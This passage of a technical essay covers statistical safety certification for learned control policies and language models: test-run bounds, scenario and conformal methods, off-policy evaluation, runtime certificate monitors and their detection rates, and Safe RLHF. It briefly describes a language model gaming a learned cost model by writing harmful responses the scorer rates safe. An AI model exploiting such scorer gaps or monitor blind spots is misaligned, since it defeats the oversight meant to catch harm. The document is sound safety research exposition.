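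For example, 10 failures in 10,000 runs give an observed failure rate of 0.1%. The bound is 0.17% with β = 5% and 0.38% with β = 10⁻⁷.

### The scenario approach and conformal prediction

Designers often want to use the same data to set a parameter and to certify the result. Suppose a robot brakes whenever an obstacle comes within x metres. The designer has records of 10,000 encounters, and each record shows how far from the obstacle the robot would have had to start braking. The designer picks the smallest x that would have prevented a collision in all of them.

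The scenario approach covers this case, where the holdout method fails because x depends on the data. It treats each recorded encounter as a constraint and bounds the probability that a new encounter violates the solution. If the problem is convex and has d adjustable parameters, the formula is the same as for a test with d − 1 failures, so each extra parameter raises the bound as much as one extra failure would. With 10,000 encounters and β = 10⁻⁷, ε is 0.0016 for one parameter, the same as for 10,000 runs without a failure, and 0.0036 for ten parameters.

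This doesn't extend to training a neural network. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of the bound, which requires 2(ln(1/β) + d)/ε samples. For a million weights and ε = 1%, that is about 200 million samples. Even with that many, the theorem wouldn't apply, because the training problem isn't convex.

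Conformal prediction works by ranking. Suppose the designer has 999 encounters and sets x to the 990th smallest braking distance. A new encounter is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it needs a longer distance than x is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This holds for any distribution of encounters.

That 1% is an average over the sets of 999 encounters the designer might have recorded, so it combines ε and β into one number. For about one set in 20, the chosen distance is too short in more than 1.57% of new encounters. To be 95% confident that this particular x is too short at most 1% of the time, the designer can exclude only the four longest distances, not the nine longest.

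*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proves that conformal ranking is a scenario problem with one parameter in which the designer discards the most extreme samples. If the designer discards r of m samples and sets d parameters, the average violation probability is at most (r + d)/(m + 1). In the braking example, this bound is (9 + 1)/1,000, the same 1%.

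When a designer only wants to know how often a finished policy fails, the holdout method gives the tightest bound. Conformal prediction requires the designer to choose the error rate before seeing the data. If the designer uses the observed number of failures instead, the bound must allow for every number that could have occurred, which makes it looser. Dietrich and colleagues compared the methods on predictions of where a simulated oscillator can go, with β = 10⁻⁹. The average bound was 2.3% for the holdout method and 2.8% for the conformal method with 1,500 samples, and 0.73% and 0.84% with 15,000. They recommend conformal prediction mainly for correcting a poor prediction.

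### Why the policy has to come before the test

Suppose a designer trains 1,000 policies, each of which fails in 1% of episodes, and tests each one for 300 episodes. Each policy has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing its test without a failure, so about 49 of them do. For each of these, the formula with β = 5% gives an upper bound of 0.994% on the failure rate. The true rate is 1%, so all of these certificates are false, and the designer is about to deploy one of the certified policies.

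The arithmetic in each test is correct, but the 95% confidence applies only to a policy chosen before the test, and here the designer used the test results to choose the policy. The error is small in this example, but the same problem arises when the candidates differ. The more policies a designer tries, the more likely a bad one is to pass by luck. Training also searches among policies, so the episodes used to train a policy can't also be used to certify it in this way.

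*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) points out that testing just two policies on the same data can double the error rate. The same problem appears in research on certificates, where Wu and colleagues argue that several published guarantees need further justification because they reuse one β for several inferences or apply a bound that holds for a fixed function to one chosen from the data.

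The simplest remedy is fresh data. The designer picks one of the 1,000 policies by any method and runs it another 300 times. If it fails 1% of the time, it again has only a 4.9% chance of passing. But the designer can't keep trying, because with 20 attempts, each on a new policy and new data, the chance that at least one such policy passes is 63%. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrects a mistake of this kind. The original paper gave an error bound of 2δ for a procedure repeated k times, where δ is the error allowed each time. The correct bound is kδ.

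A union bound divides β among the candidates. For 1,000 policies and an overall β of 5%, each test must have a β of 0.005%, which takes 986 clean runs per policy instead of 299. With probability at least 95%, every certificate is then correct, so the designer can deploy any policy that passes. The number of runs needed per policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but a neural network with a million 16-bit weights can represent up to 2^16,000,000 policies. Certifying whichever one training produces at ε = 1% would take about 1.1 billion clean runs. With infinitely many policies, the union bound fails, as *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) notes.

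A third remedy is a bound that holds for every policy in a family at once, without a separate test of each. The designer can then search the family without invalidating the bound. Such a bound needs some structure that connects the policies to each other or to the data.

### Carrying a bound over to a changed policy

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, use closeness to a tested policy. The designer first tests a base policy and obtains a bound ε_base with confidence 1 − β. The new policy may then make any action more likely than the base policy does, but by no more than a factor of α. An episode with T steps is a sequence of T such choices, so no sequence becomes more than α^T times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a violation gives

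ε_new ≤ α^T ε_base.

The environment's probabilities appear on both sides and cancel, so the designer doesn't need to know them. Confidence remains at 1 − β for every policy within the factor α, because the only statistical claim is about the base policy. The bound can also be computed before the new policy runs, so it can cover the policies used during training.

SPoRt enforces the limit by replacing the new policy's action distribution at each step with the nearest one that respects the factor α. For the bell-shaped distributions in the paper, this makes the new policy less random than the base policy. A base policy that always does nearly the same thing therefore allows only small changes.

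Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave a bound of 0.009 on its failure rate, with β = 10⁻⁷. They then trained the robot to arrive sooner. They had already made the robot decide a tenth as often and cut the maximum episode length, T, to 21 steps, because T is the exponent in the bound.

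Even so, the bound reaches 0.1 at α = 1.12 and 1 at about α = 1.25, where it no longer rules out any failure rate. At α = 1.12, the average successful episode was 2% shorter than under the base policy, but the guarantee was 11 times weaker. For an episode of 100 steps, the guarantee would weaken by the same factor at an α of only 1.02.

Direct tests of the new policies gave bounds of about 0.025 over this whole range. Each test used 1,000 episodes. With β = 10⁻⁷, a test of that size can't establish a bound below 0.016 even if no episode fails, so the true failure rates were probably well under 0.025. A policy trained with the restriction still had a test bound of 0.025 at α = 100, and its successful episodes were 14% shorter. A policy trained without regard to the hazard became much less safe at that setting, and its average path crossed the hazard.

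The bound is loose because it assumes that all the added probability goes to sequences that end in failure, whereas a policy that improves will usually shift probability towards safe sequences as well. A designer could use the bound to limit the risk of a new policy's first trials, then freeze the policy and test it again to get a tighter bound.

### One set of samples for every policy

Lu and Yi bound the violation probability of every candidate policy by estimating the environment instead of the policies. Suppose the delivery robot in the corridor has driven past the stairwell 10,000 times and fallen 100 times. With β = 5%, the risk per drive is at most 1.2%, so a policy that always drives falls in at most 1.2% of deliveries. A policy that drives a quarter of the time makes 0.4 drives per delivery on average, so it falls in at most 0.5%. The same estimate can be used to bound the failure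 rate of any other policy, including one the designer thinks of after seeing the data.

For larger problems, their method has four steps:

1. For every state and action, it draws n samples of the next state from a simulator that can start anywhere.
2. It forms a confidence set for each state and action. The set contains every distribution of next states close enough to the observed frequencies, including some that give a positive probability to next states that never came up.
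3. For each candidate policy, it works backwards from the end of the episode to compute an upper bound on the violation probability.
4. Among the policies whose bound is within the limit, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

In the third step, the state again includes the remaining cost budget b, and q is the upper bound on the violation probability. At the end, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. Before that,

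q(s, b, t) = max over p in the confidence set of Σ p(s′) q(s′, b′, t + 1),

where s′ is the next state and b′ is the budget left after paying for the action. The method rounds the starting budget down and every cost up, so rounding can't hide a violation. If all the confidence sets contain the true probabilities, q is at least the true violation probability for every policy. The union bound covers only the pairs of states and actions, which are far fewer than the policies.

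Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is

SA × [1/((1 − γ)³g²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)].

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, and g is the loss of reward the designer will accept compared with the best policy that stays below the violation limit by a margin ρ. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99, g = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the formula gives 20 billion samples, half for the reward and half for safety. Lu and Yi prove that no method can use far fewer samples in the worst case. The reward term is the same as for learning without a safety limit, so limiting the violation probability doesn't make the reward harder to learn from data.

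The best policy can still be hard to compute. The theorem assumes an oracle, a planning program that finds a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the safety check. Lu and Yi don't show that such a program can run in a reasonable time. They also assume a known limit on the number of possible next states for each action, and the guarantee covers only policies that don't randomise. For randomised policies, they train a policy on sampled episodes and then test it on fresh ones. If the policy fails the test, the algorithm returns "unresolved".

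The experiment tested the main method on a simulated power grid with 14 nodes and one battery. The constraint allowed the total overload to exceed a threshold in at most 15% of episodes. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best policy every time. A competing method limited the average overload instead, tightly enough for Markov's inequality to guarantee the same 15%. It returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. With perfect knowledge of the grid, its reward would have been only 0.2% lower, so the main method's main benefit on this small problem was that it needed less data.

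### Testing a new policy on old data

Sometimes a designer has thousands of episodes from an old policy and wants to bound a new policy's failure rate before running it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) provides a lower bound on the new policy's expected return. If the return is 1 for a safe episode and 0 for a violation, this is a lower bound on the probability that an episode is safe.

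The method is importance sampling. It multiplies the return of each old episode by a weight,

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ)/π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

which is how much more likely the new policy was to choose the same actions. Episodes typical of the new policy count for more, and the weighted average is correct in expectation.

The difficulty is that the weights can have a high variance. Suppose the old policy picks one of two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy picks the first action 90% of the time. An episode's weight is multiplied by 1.8 for each first action and by 0.2 for each second one. The average weight is 1, but the variance is about 20,000, because one episode in a million has a weight of about 127,000. If nearly every episode is safe, estimating the new policy's probability of safety to within a standard error of 0.01 takes about 200 million old episodes. Running the new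 policy directly would take at most 2,500. The largest weight, 1.8²⁰, is also SPoRt's factor α^T, so both methods have the same trouble with long episodes.

A valid bound has to allow for huge weights that didn't appear in the sample. Thomas and colleagues cap each weighted return at a value c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound remains valid. They then subtract a term for the observed spread and another equal to

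7c ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)).

With 1,000 episodes, β = 5% and c = 100, the second term alone is 0.86, while the maximum return is 1. A smaller cap shrinks this term but discards more of the average. In a test with similarly skewed data, the bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials at each sample size, despite a permitted error rate of 5%. Two standard statistical methods gave tighter bounds, but they rely on approximations that can push the error rate above 5%.

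*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines importance sampling with an estimated value function to reduce variance. In a simulation of a car climbing a hill, this led to much larger improvements than importance sampling alone, which could not be used to accept policies very different from the old one.

Thomas and colleagues turned their bound into a learning algorithm that avoids the selection problem. It uses a fifth of the old episodes to find one candidate policy and the rest to test it. The algorithm outputs the candidate if the lower bound on its return is high enough, and "no solution found" otherwise. With the cautious bound, the probability that it outputs a policy below the required standard is at most β, which the user chooses.

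Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalised this into what they call Seldonian algorithms, after a fictional character. The user defines a measure g that is positive when the algorithm's output is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

P(g(output) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − β,

where the probability is over the training data. The user doesn't need to know in advance which policies are acceptable. For reinforcement learning, g can compare how often some harm occurs under the new policy and under the old one. The guarantee is then relative. If the old policy fails in 5% of episodes, the new one may too.

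Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original treatment with one to five months of data. By the formula for clean runs, 200 trials without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1.5%. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that an average is normally distributed.

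### When only the noise is unknown

Data can also fill a gap in a model-based proof. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows how the system responds to a disturbance but not how likely each disturbance is. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to β and "approximately" to ε. The method searches for a barrier certificate that holds for every recorded disturbance, then bounds the probability that the certificate fails for a new one. Because the certificate depends on the data, the paper uses the scenario approach and other bounds that hold for all candidate certificates at once.

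In the windy hall, suppose the designer records 10,000 gusts and the strongest would push the robot 0.9 metres. If the robot is within 1.8 metres of the centre line, it stays within that distance after any gust up to that strength, since 1.8/2 + 0.9 = 1.8. With β = 10⁻⁷, the chance of a stronger gust is at most 0.16% per step, so the chance that the robot leaves this region within 100 steps is at most 15%.

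A hundred clean episodes of 100 steps would give the same 15%, so the model doesn't reduce the amount of data in this case. But the designer can record gusts without running the robot, and the bound holds from every starting point in the region.

The bound weakens as the time span grows. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, remove the time limit, but they need to know the full range of possible disturbances. They prove that a system can have a positive chance of staying safe forever only if the safe set contains a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. The windy hall contains such a region if gusts never exceed 1 metre. Their method first computes such a region from the model, then uses samples to bound the probability that the system fails to reach it safely within a set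 number of steps.

If the designer doesn't know the system's response either, the barrier method proves much less. For this case, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues gives a guarantee for a single step. With confidence 1 − β, from at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set, the system has a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of staying in the set at the next step. Wu and colleagues suggest applying this at every step while the system runs, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the safety of every trajectory. As with the certificates that Kong and colleagues checked at random states, the policy may pass through the exceptional states in every episode. Running complete episodes avoids this problem because it samples states as often as the policy visits them.

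## When reality differs from what was certified

Each of these guarantees depends on assumptions about the dynamics, the starting conditions, the policy, the definition of harm and the mathematics. When an assumption fails, the guarantee may no longer apply to the real system, and the certificate does not show that the assumption has failed.

### Wrong dynamics

The robot near the cliff had a proven risk of falling of at most 1.4%, assuming a 0.3 chance of stepping towards the edge. If the true chance is 0.4, perhaps because the ground slopes, the risk is (0.4/0.6)⁵, or about 13%. The proof was correct under its assumption, but at 0.4 the certificate V(x) = (7/3)^x rises by 19% per step on average, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. Even a true chance of 0.35 triples the risk to 4.5%, and at 0.5 the robot is certain to fall eventually.

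A looser certificate can tolerate some error. The function 2^x, which proved a bound of 3.1%, stays valid for any chance up to one in three, so a designer who can't measure the slope precisely might prefer it.

Constrained learners that train in a simulator have the same problem. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that a policy that meets its constraints in training may easily violate them in the real environment. Their algorithm applies the constraint to the worst case in a set of possible environments. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a similar idea on a simulated running robot. All the methods it compares were safe in training. Under altered dynamics, the policy trained with perturbations kept its peak cost under the limit and earned the highest reward. However, the perturbation parameter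 was 2.0 in training and 1.5 in the test, so this doesn't show how the policy performs under changes larger than those it trained on.

### Changed starts and surroundings

A bound from test runs applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose a robot completes 10,000 test runs without a violation, which bounds its violation probability at 0.16% with β = 10⁻⁷. If 1% of those runs started on a loading ramp but half of all later deliveries do, ramp starts are 50 times as common and the bound rises to 8%. If no test run started on the ramp, the data give no bound for ramp starts. They also give none for new surroundings, such as a hallway that now has children in it.

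A model-based certificate is more useful for new starting points because it assigns a value to every state. If the robot near the cliff starts two steps closer to the edge, the same function gives a bound of V(2)/V(5) = (3/7)³, or 7.9%. The guarantee is weaker, but the designer can calculate it without new data. This does not extend to new surroundings, because they change the dynamics that the model describes.

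### Learning after certification

For the robot near the cliff, the 0.3 depends on both the ground and the policy. An update that makes the policy step towards the edge more often has the same effect as a steeper slope. The certificate covers only the policy the designer checked, so any further training requires a new check, unless something like SPoRt's limit on policy changes extends the old bound to the new policy.

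Certifying 50 updates with ε and β both at 0.1% takes about 345,000 clean runs in total. Even then, the chance that at least one certificate is false can reach 5%.

### Harms that the cost leaves out

If the cost function or the unsafe set leaves out a real harm, neither constrained learning nor a certificate protects against it, even with a perfect dynamics model and unlimited data.

Suppose the delivery robot can avoid the stairwell by cutting through a busy office. This route earns 6.5 points, more than the 6 for creeping, but the robot has a 5% chance of knocking into someone. The cost counts only falls. With a budget of 0.004, the best policy drives past the stairwell in 40% of deliveries and cuts through the office in the other 60%, so the robot hits someone in 3% of deliveries. If the designer lowers the budget to zero for safety, the robot always goes through the office and hits someone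 in 5% of deliveries, even though a certificate could correctly prove that it never falls down the stairs under this policy.

A constrained learner makes such gaps worse because it looks for reward wherever the cost is zero. A certificate doesn't steer the policy, but the policy usually comes from an optimiser that does. The problem is harder when the cost is a learned model, as it often is for language models.

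### Errors in the proof or the checker

The proof itself can be wrong. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended control barrier functions to systems with continuous random disturbances. According to one of its theorems, the system stays safe forever with probability 1 if the controller keeps the average rate of change of the barrier function h at or above −h.

Without randomness, this condition keeps the system safe, because h can shrink no faster than exponentially and so never reaches zero. With randomness, the condition limits only the average motion. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a simple counterexample using Brownian motion, which is random wandering with no preferred direction. If h is the distance to the edge of the safe region, its average rate of change is zero, which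 is above −h, so the condition holds. Yet a robot that starts 1 metre from the edge, and whose position has a standard deviation of 1 metre after a minute, has a 32% chance of crossing the edge in the first minute and a 92% chance within 100 minutes.

The mistake is in an induction. The original proof picks a level slightly inside the edge and divides time into intervals, with h alternately below and above that level. It then shows that the claim holds on each interval in turn, which would be enough if the intervals covered all of time. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses it infinitely often within any period immediately afterwards, however short. All the later intervals therefore begin and end at the same moment, and the induction doesn't cover any time after it.

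According to *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions for Economics* (2023), researchers had used the condition in many applications, and it had over 50 citations. Andrew Clark, who made the original claim, co-wrote the correction.

So and colleagues also derive a condition that does guarantee safety with probability 1. It adds a term σ²/h, where σ is the size of the random disturbance in h. In the example, the controller would have to push the robot away from the edge at about 10 metres per minute when it is 10 centimetres away, and at about 100 metres per minute when it is 1 centimetre away. No real motor can match this all the way to the edge. Even a push that grows without limit can fail if it grows too slowly, as one proportional to 1/√h still leaves some chance of reaching the edge.

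The checking program can also be wrong, or be given the wrong inputs. The grid verifier in the section on model-based proofs needs the environment's Lipschitz constant. In that section's example, a constant of 1 meant that V had to fall by more than 0.3 at every grid point. If the true constant is 2, V has to fall by more than 0.5, but a verifier given 1 would still accept a fall of 0.4. Test runs don't depend on that constant or on the induction, so they are useful even when a proof exists.

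### One proof for many models

One way to handle uncertain dynamics is to prove the bound for a range of models. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats each unknown parameter as an extra state variable that never changes. A certificate is then a function V(x, u) of the state x and the parameters u, and it must meet the usual conditions for every u in a chosen region.

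For the robot near the cliff, let u be the chance of a step towards the edge. The function

V(x, u) = ((1 − u)/u)^x

has a constant average for every u between 0 and 0.5. If the designer knows only that u is between 0.3 and 0.4, the bound for the whole region is the worst one, 13%. The wider assumption therefore makes the guarantee about nine times weaker. If the region includes 0.5, there is no useful bound.

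The method assumes that u stays fixed during a run, so it doesn't cover a slope that gets steeper along the way. The simpler function (3/2)^x proves the same 13% and also covers that case, because its average never rises for any u up to 0.4, even if u changes at every step. The method's proof may also rely on a policy that depends on u, which a designer can't use without knowing u when the system runs. This doesn't matter in one of Mallik and Žikelić's worked examples, because the policy always takes the largest action available.

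Their program handles only models and certificates that it can write as polynomials. It divides the parameter space into boxes and tries to prove, for each box, either that some policy reaches a target with at least 90% probability or that every policy misses it with at least 10% probability. If it can prove neither, it splits the box in half and tries again. In a test with one state variable and two kinds of uncertainty, one solver reduced the undecided share of the parameter space to 12.5% in about three minutes. Another reduced it to 40% but not to 30% within the 15-minute limit.

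### Betting against the certificate

A designer can also check the certificate while the system runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, by Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, does this with a betting game. A single step can't refute a certificate, because V may rise by chance even if it falls on average. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence over many steps:

1. It starts with a wealth of 1.
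2. Before each step, it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only what it has already observed.
3. After the step, it computes a score W from the change in V, minus the change that the certificate allows. It scales the score so that W is never below −1.
4. It multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW.
5. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 1/δ, for example 20 for δ = 5%.

If the certificate holds, the average score is at most zero, so wealth can't grow on average, whatever the stakes. This makes wealth a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This limit on false alarms holds however long the monitor runs, and running it doesn't require knowing the true dynamics.

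For the robot near the cliff, the score can be the percentage change in (7/3)^x, which is +133% for a step towards the edge and −57% for a step away. With a stake of 0.25, each step multiplies wealth by 1.33 or 0.86. At the certified 0.3 chance of a step towards the edge, these factors average to 1. At the true chance of 0.4, wealth tends to grow by about 2.3% per step, so it takes roughly 130 steps to reach 20.

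That is often too late, because robots that fall do so after 25 steps on average, and about three quarters of the falls happen within 31 steps, before the wealth can reach 20. A stake of 0.25 also makes wealth grow fastest in the long run when the true chance is 0.4.

With a stake of 1, wealth equals V, and the alarm sounds one step from the edge. An alarm therefore precedes every fall, but the robot has only one step to react. This monitor also usually fails to detect that the certificate is false. It raises an alarm in only 20% of runs, because the robot usually drifts away from the cliff, which wipes out the wealth. With the smaller stake, nearly every run that doesn't end in a fall eventually triggers an alarm.

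A theorem in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* limits the delay in detecting a persistent violation. If the average score stays at or above 0.1, no score exceeds 1 and the monitor stakes 0.05 from its starting wealth of 1, it raises an alarm within about 4,800 steps with 95% probability (for δ = 5%). For an average score of 0.01 and a stake of 0.005, the limit is about 480,000 steps. An accident may still happen before the alarm.

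### How often monitors notice

The monitor has to predict the next score to choose a good stake. Giacobbe and colleagues compared weighting all past scores equally, giving more weight to recent ones, and giving more weight to ones from nearby states. The table shows in how many of 50 runs the monitor raised an alarm after a change made the certificate false. If it did so in at least half the runs, the table also gives the median delay in steps.

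| Change | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

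In the building and the tanks, the certificate failed only in some states and still held on average over the run. Equal weighting therefore missed the problem, while weighting by nearby states often found it. With the 5% weaker controller, the certificate was false at every step, but each monitor missed this in more than half of the runs because the effect was small compared with the random variation. Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 neural certificates from Badings and colleagues under altered dynamics. The best monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the other two in about 11%.

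In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) connected a similar monitor to an emergency stop for a simulated robot arm, whose policy turns camera images and written instructions into movements. For each of three tasks, they trained a barrier function on 20 normal runs but did not prove it valid. They then introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by up to 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop, compared with 19 with it. The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault.

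In many of the 19 failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, too fast for the monitor. Cao and colleagues had already made the monitor more sensitive by lowering the alarm threshold early in each run. This raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs.

These limits apply to each run separately, because the monitor's wealth resets to 1 at the start of each run. A 5% limit allows an average of up to 50 false alarms in 1,000 runs. The designer can divide the 5% among the runs, but then each alarm needs more evidence.

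An alarm doesn't necessarily mean danger. In another of Cao and colleagues' tests, a disturbance made the certificate false and led to alarms in 47% of runs, but the system never left its safe set. The monitor also doesn't detect harms that the unsafe set leaves out. For the robot arm, "unsafe" meant only leaving a box-shaped workspace, so smashing a bottle inside the box would count as safe. Stopping must also be safe. An arm on a table can lock its joints, but a drone in flight can't simply switch off its motors.

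### Adapting to the change

A constrained learner that keeps training after deployment can change its behaviour instead of just stopping, but it detects many changes in its environment only through their effect on cost. If a slippery floor doubles the risk per drive, the corridor robot with a budget of 0.004 falls about eight times in 1,000 deliveries instead of four. That is still weak evidence of a change, because the old risk would produce eight or more falls 5% of the time. A certificate monitor can detect a change from steps towards danger that do no harm, but a learner can do so only if its cost also rises before the accident.

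The Lagrangian method needs overruns to adapt, since the multiplier λ rises only when cost exceeds the budget. In the one-decision example, if the reward of the risky action rises from 10 to 20, the right multiplier rises from 8 to 18. With η = 1, the learner must exceed its budget by a total of 10 to reach the new multiplier, which takes about 14 risky rounds in a row.

How much a learner violates its constraints while adapting also depends on how fast the world changes. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) studies a simpler problem without states, where the constraint shifts by at most v per round. Over T rounds, the bound on total violation is of order √(Tv) + Tv. Ignoring constants, the bound for 10,000 rounds is about 2 if v is 0.0001 and 110 if v is 0.01.

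*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) proves that total violation grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the constraints change arbitrarily between episodes. The constants are so large that, with 20 states, five actions and five steps of cost at most 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible violation for roughly the first 750 million episodes. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) splits the strong violation into a part due to wrong estimates and a part due to imperfect optimisation, and proves that the second part also grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors.

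Noisy cost readings make adaptation harder still. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) considers two worlds in which the best permitted actions are opposites and only noisy readings of the constraint distinguish them. A learner that guarantees an expected violation of at most B over T rounds must have an expected regret of at least

(T/4) exp(−4B²/(σ²T))

in some problem, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 10,000 rounds, σ = 1 and B = 50, that is about 920. Keeping the violation to order √T forces the regret to grow in proportion to T.

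A designer can combine the two approaches by letting the monitor stop a run and the learner use the data. Cao and colleagues did this with the robot arm, using three extra runs for each task and fault to correct the policy's commands. The number of faulty runs in which the arm completed its task rose from 12 to 101 out of 180, and the number in which it left the workspace fell from 83 to 1. With the standard alarm threshold, the monitor stopped runs later, so the learner had longer recordings. The corrected policy then completed the task in 112 runs instead of 101. However, before the correction, the arm had left the workspace in 40 runs instead of 19, even with the monitor stopping runs.

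## Cost limits and proofs for language models and general AI

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the conversation so far, its action is the next piece of text, and in the simplest case an episode is one prompt and one response. Cost limits carry over, but the environment doesn't report the cost. A robot's sensors can register a collision, but someone has to judge whether a response is harmful, and training produces too many responses for people to judge them all. Developers therefore train a second model to predict human judgements, and the limit applies to its predictions. Proofs are harder to carry over because they need a model of what happens after a person reads the text or an agent acts on it.

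### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response people prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Each preference has to cover both helpfulness and harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so each annotator must decide which matters more.

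Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements. Their annotators ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each response as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response. The harmlessness rankings and the labels trained a cost model c(x, y), whose scores should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The language model then had to

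maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where the average is over the training prompts and the model's responses to them. Dai and colleagues enforced this limit with the Lagrangian method.

They had started from a stricter requirement, that no response to any prompt should have a positive cost. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a condition on every possible response. This weakened the requirement more than it would for a robot. A robot's costs are never negative, so a limit on their average also limits the share of very costly episodes. With a language model, harmless responses have negative costs, which offset the costs of harmful responses. If half the responses score −3 and the other half +2, the average is −0.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though half the responses are harmful.

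Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds of collecting judgements, training new reward and cost models, and training the language model. From the second round on, they also looked for prompts that drew harmful responses from the model and added them to the training prompts. On a separate set of evaluation prompts, annotators labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. They also rated the final model as more helpful.

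The drop from 53% to 2% came from the whole procedure, including the new attack prompts, so it can't all be attributed to the multiplier. Two comparisons help to isolate parts of the method. Conventional RLHF on the first round's responses, with one combined preference, made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adaptive multiplier.

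In the third round, the cost model's classification of responses as safe or unsafe was wrong for about one response in seven. A language model trained against it can raise its reward by writing harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe.

### When the scorer is biased

Later work has modified nearly every part of this method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several variants, including SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Its own method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

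A learned cost can rank responses correctly and still get the overall rate of harm wrong. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, studied this problem with a small model that reads both text and images. The model was allowed to assist with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of legitimate ones. A second open model estimated the probability that each response was harmful or a refusal. These probabilities served as the costs, so the costs were never negative and their average estimated a rate.

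Suppose the scorer's average is too high by b. When the multiplier settles between zero and its maximum, the scorer's average equals the limit ε, so the true rate is

ε − b.

Han's scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so the model would have needed a true refusal rate of −6% to meet the 10% limit. The multiplier for refusals kept rising even though the model was refusing only about 2% of legitimate requests. This pressure against refusals weakened the limit on harm. Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled responses, which reduced the bias to about one percentage point.

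The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also cancelled the multiplier's effect. GRPO generates several responses to a prompt and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. Suppose two responses to a harmful request have harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the harm probability and λ the multiplier. With λ = 0 the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, and with λ = 4 they are 0 and −2. After rescaling, both pairs become +1 and −1, so a higher multiplier has no effect on these responses. Rescaling the reward and the cost separately, before applying the multiplier, solves this.

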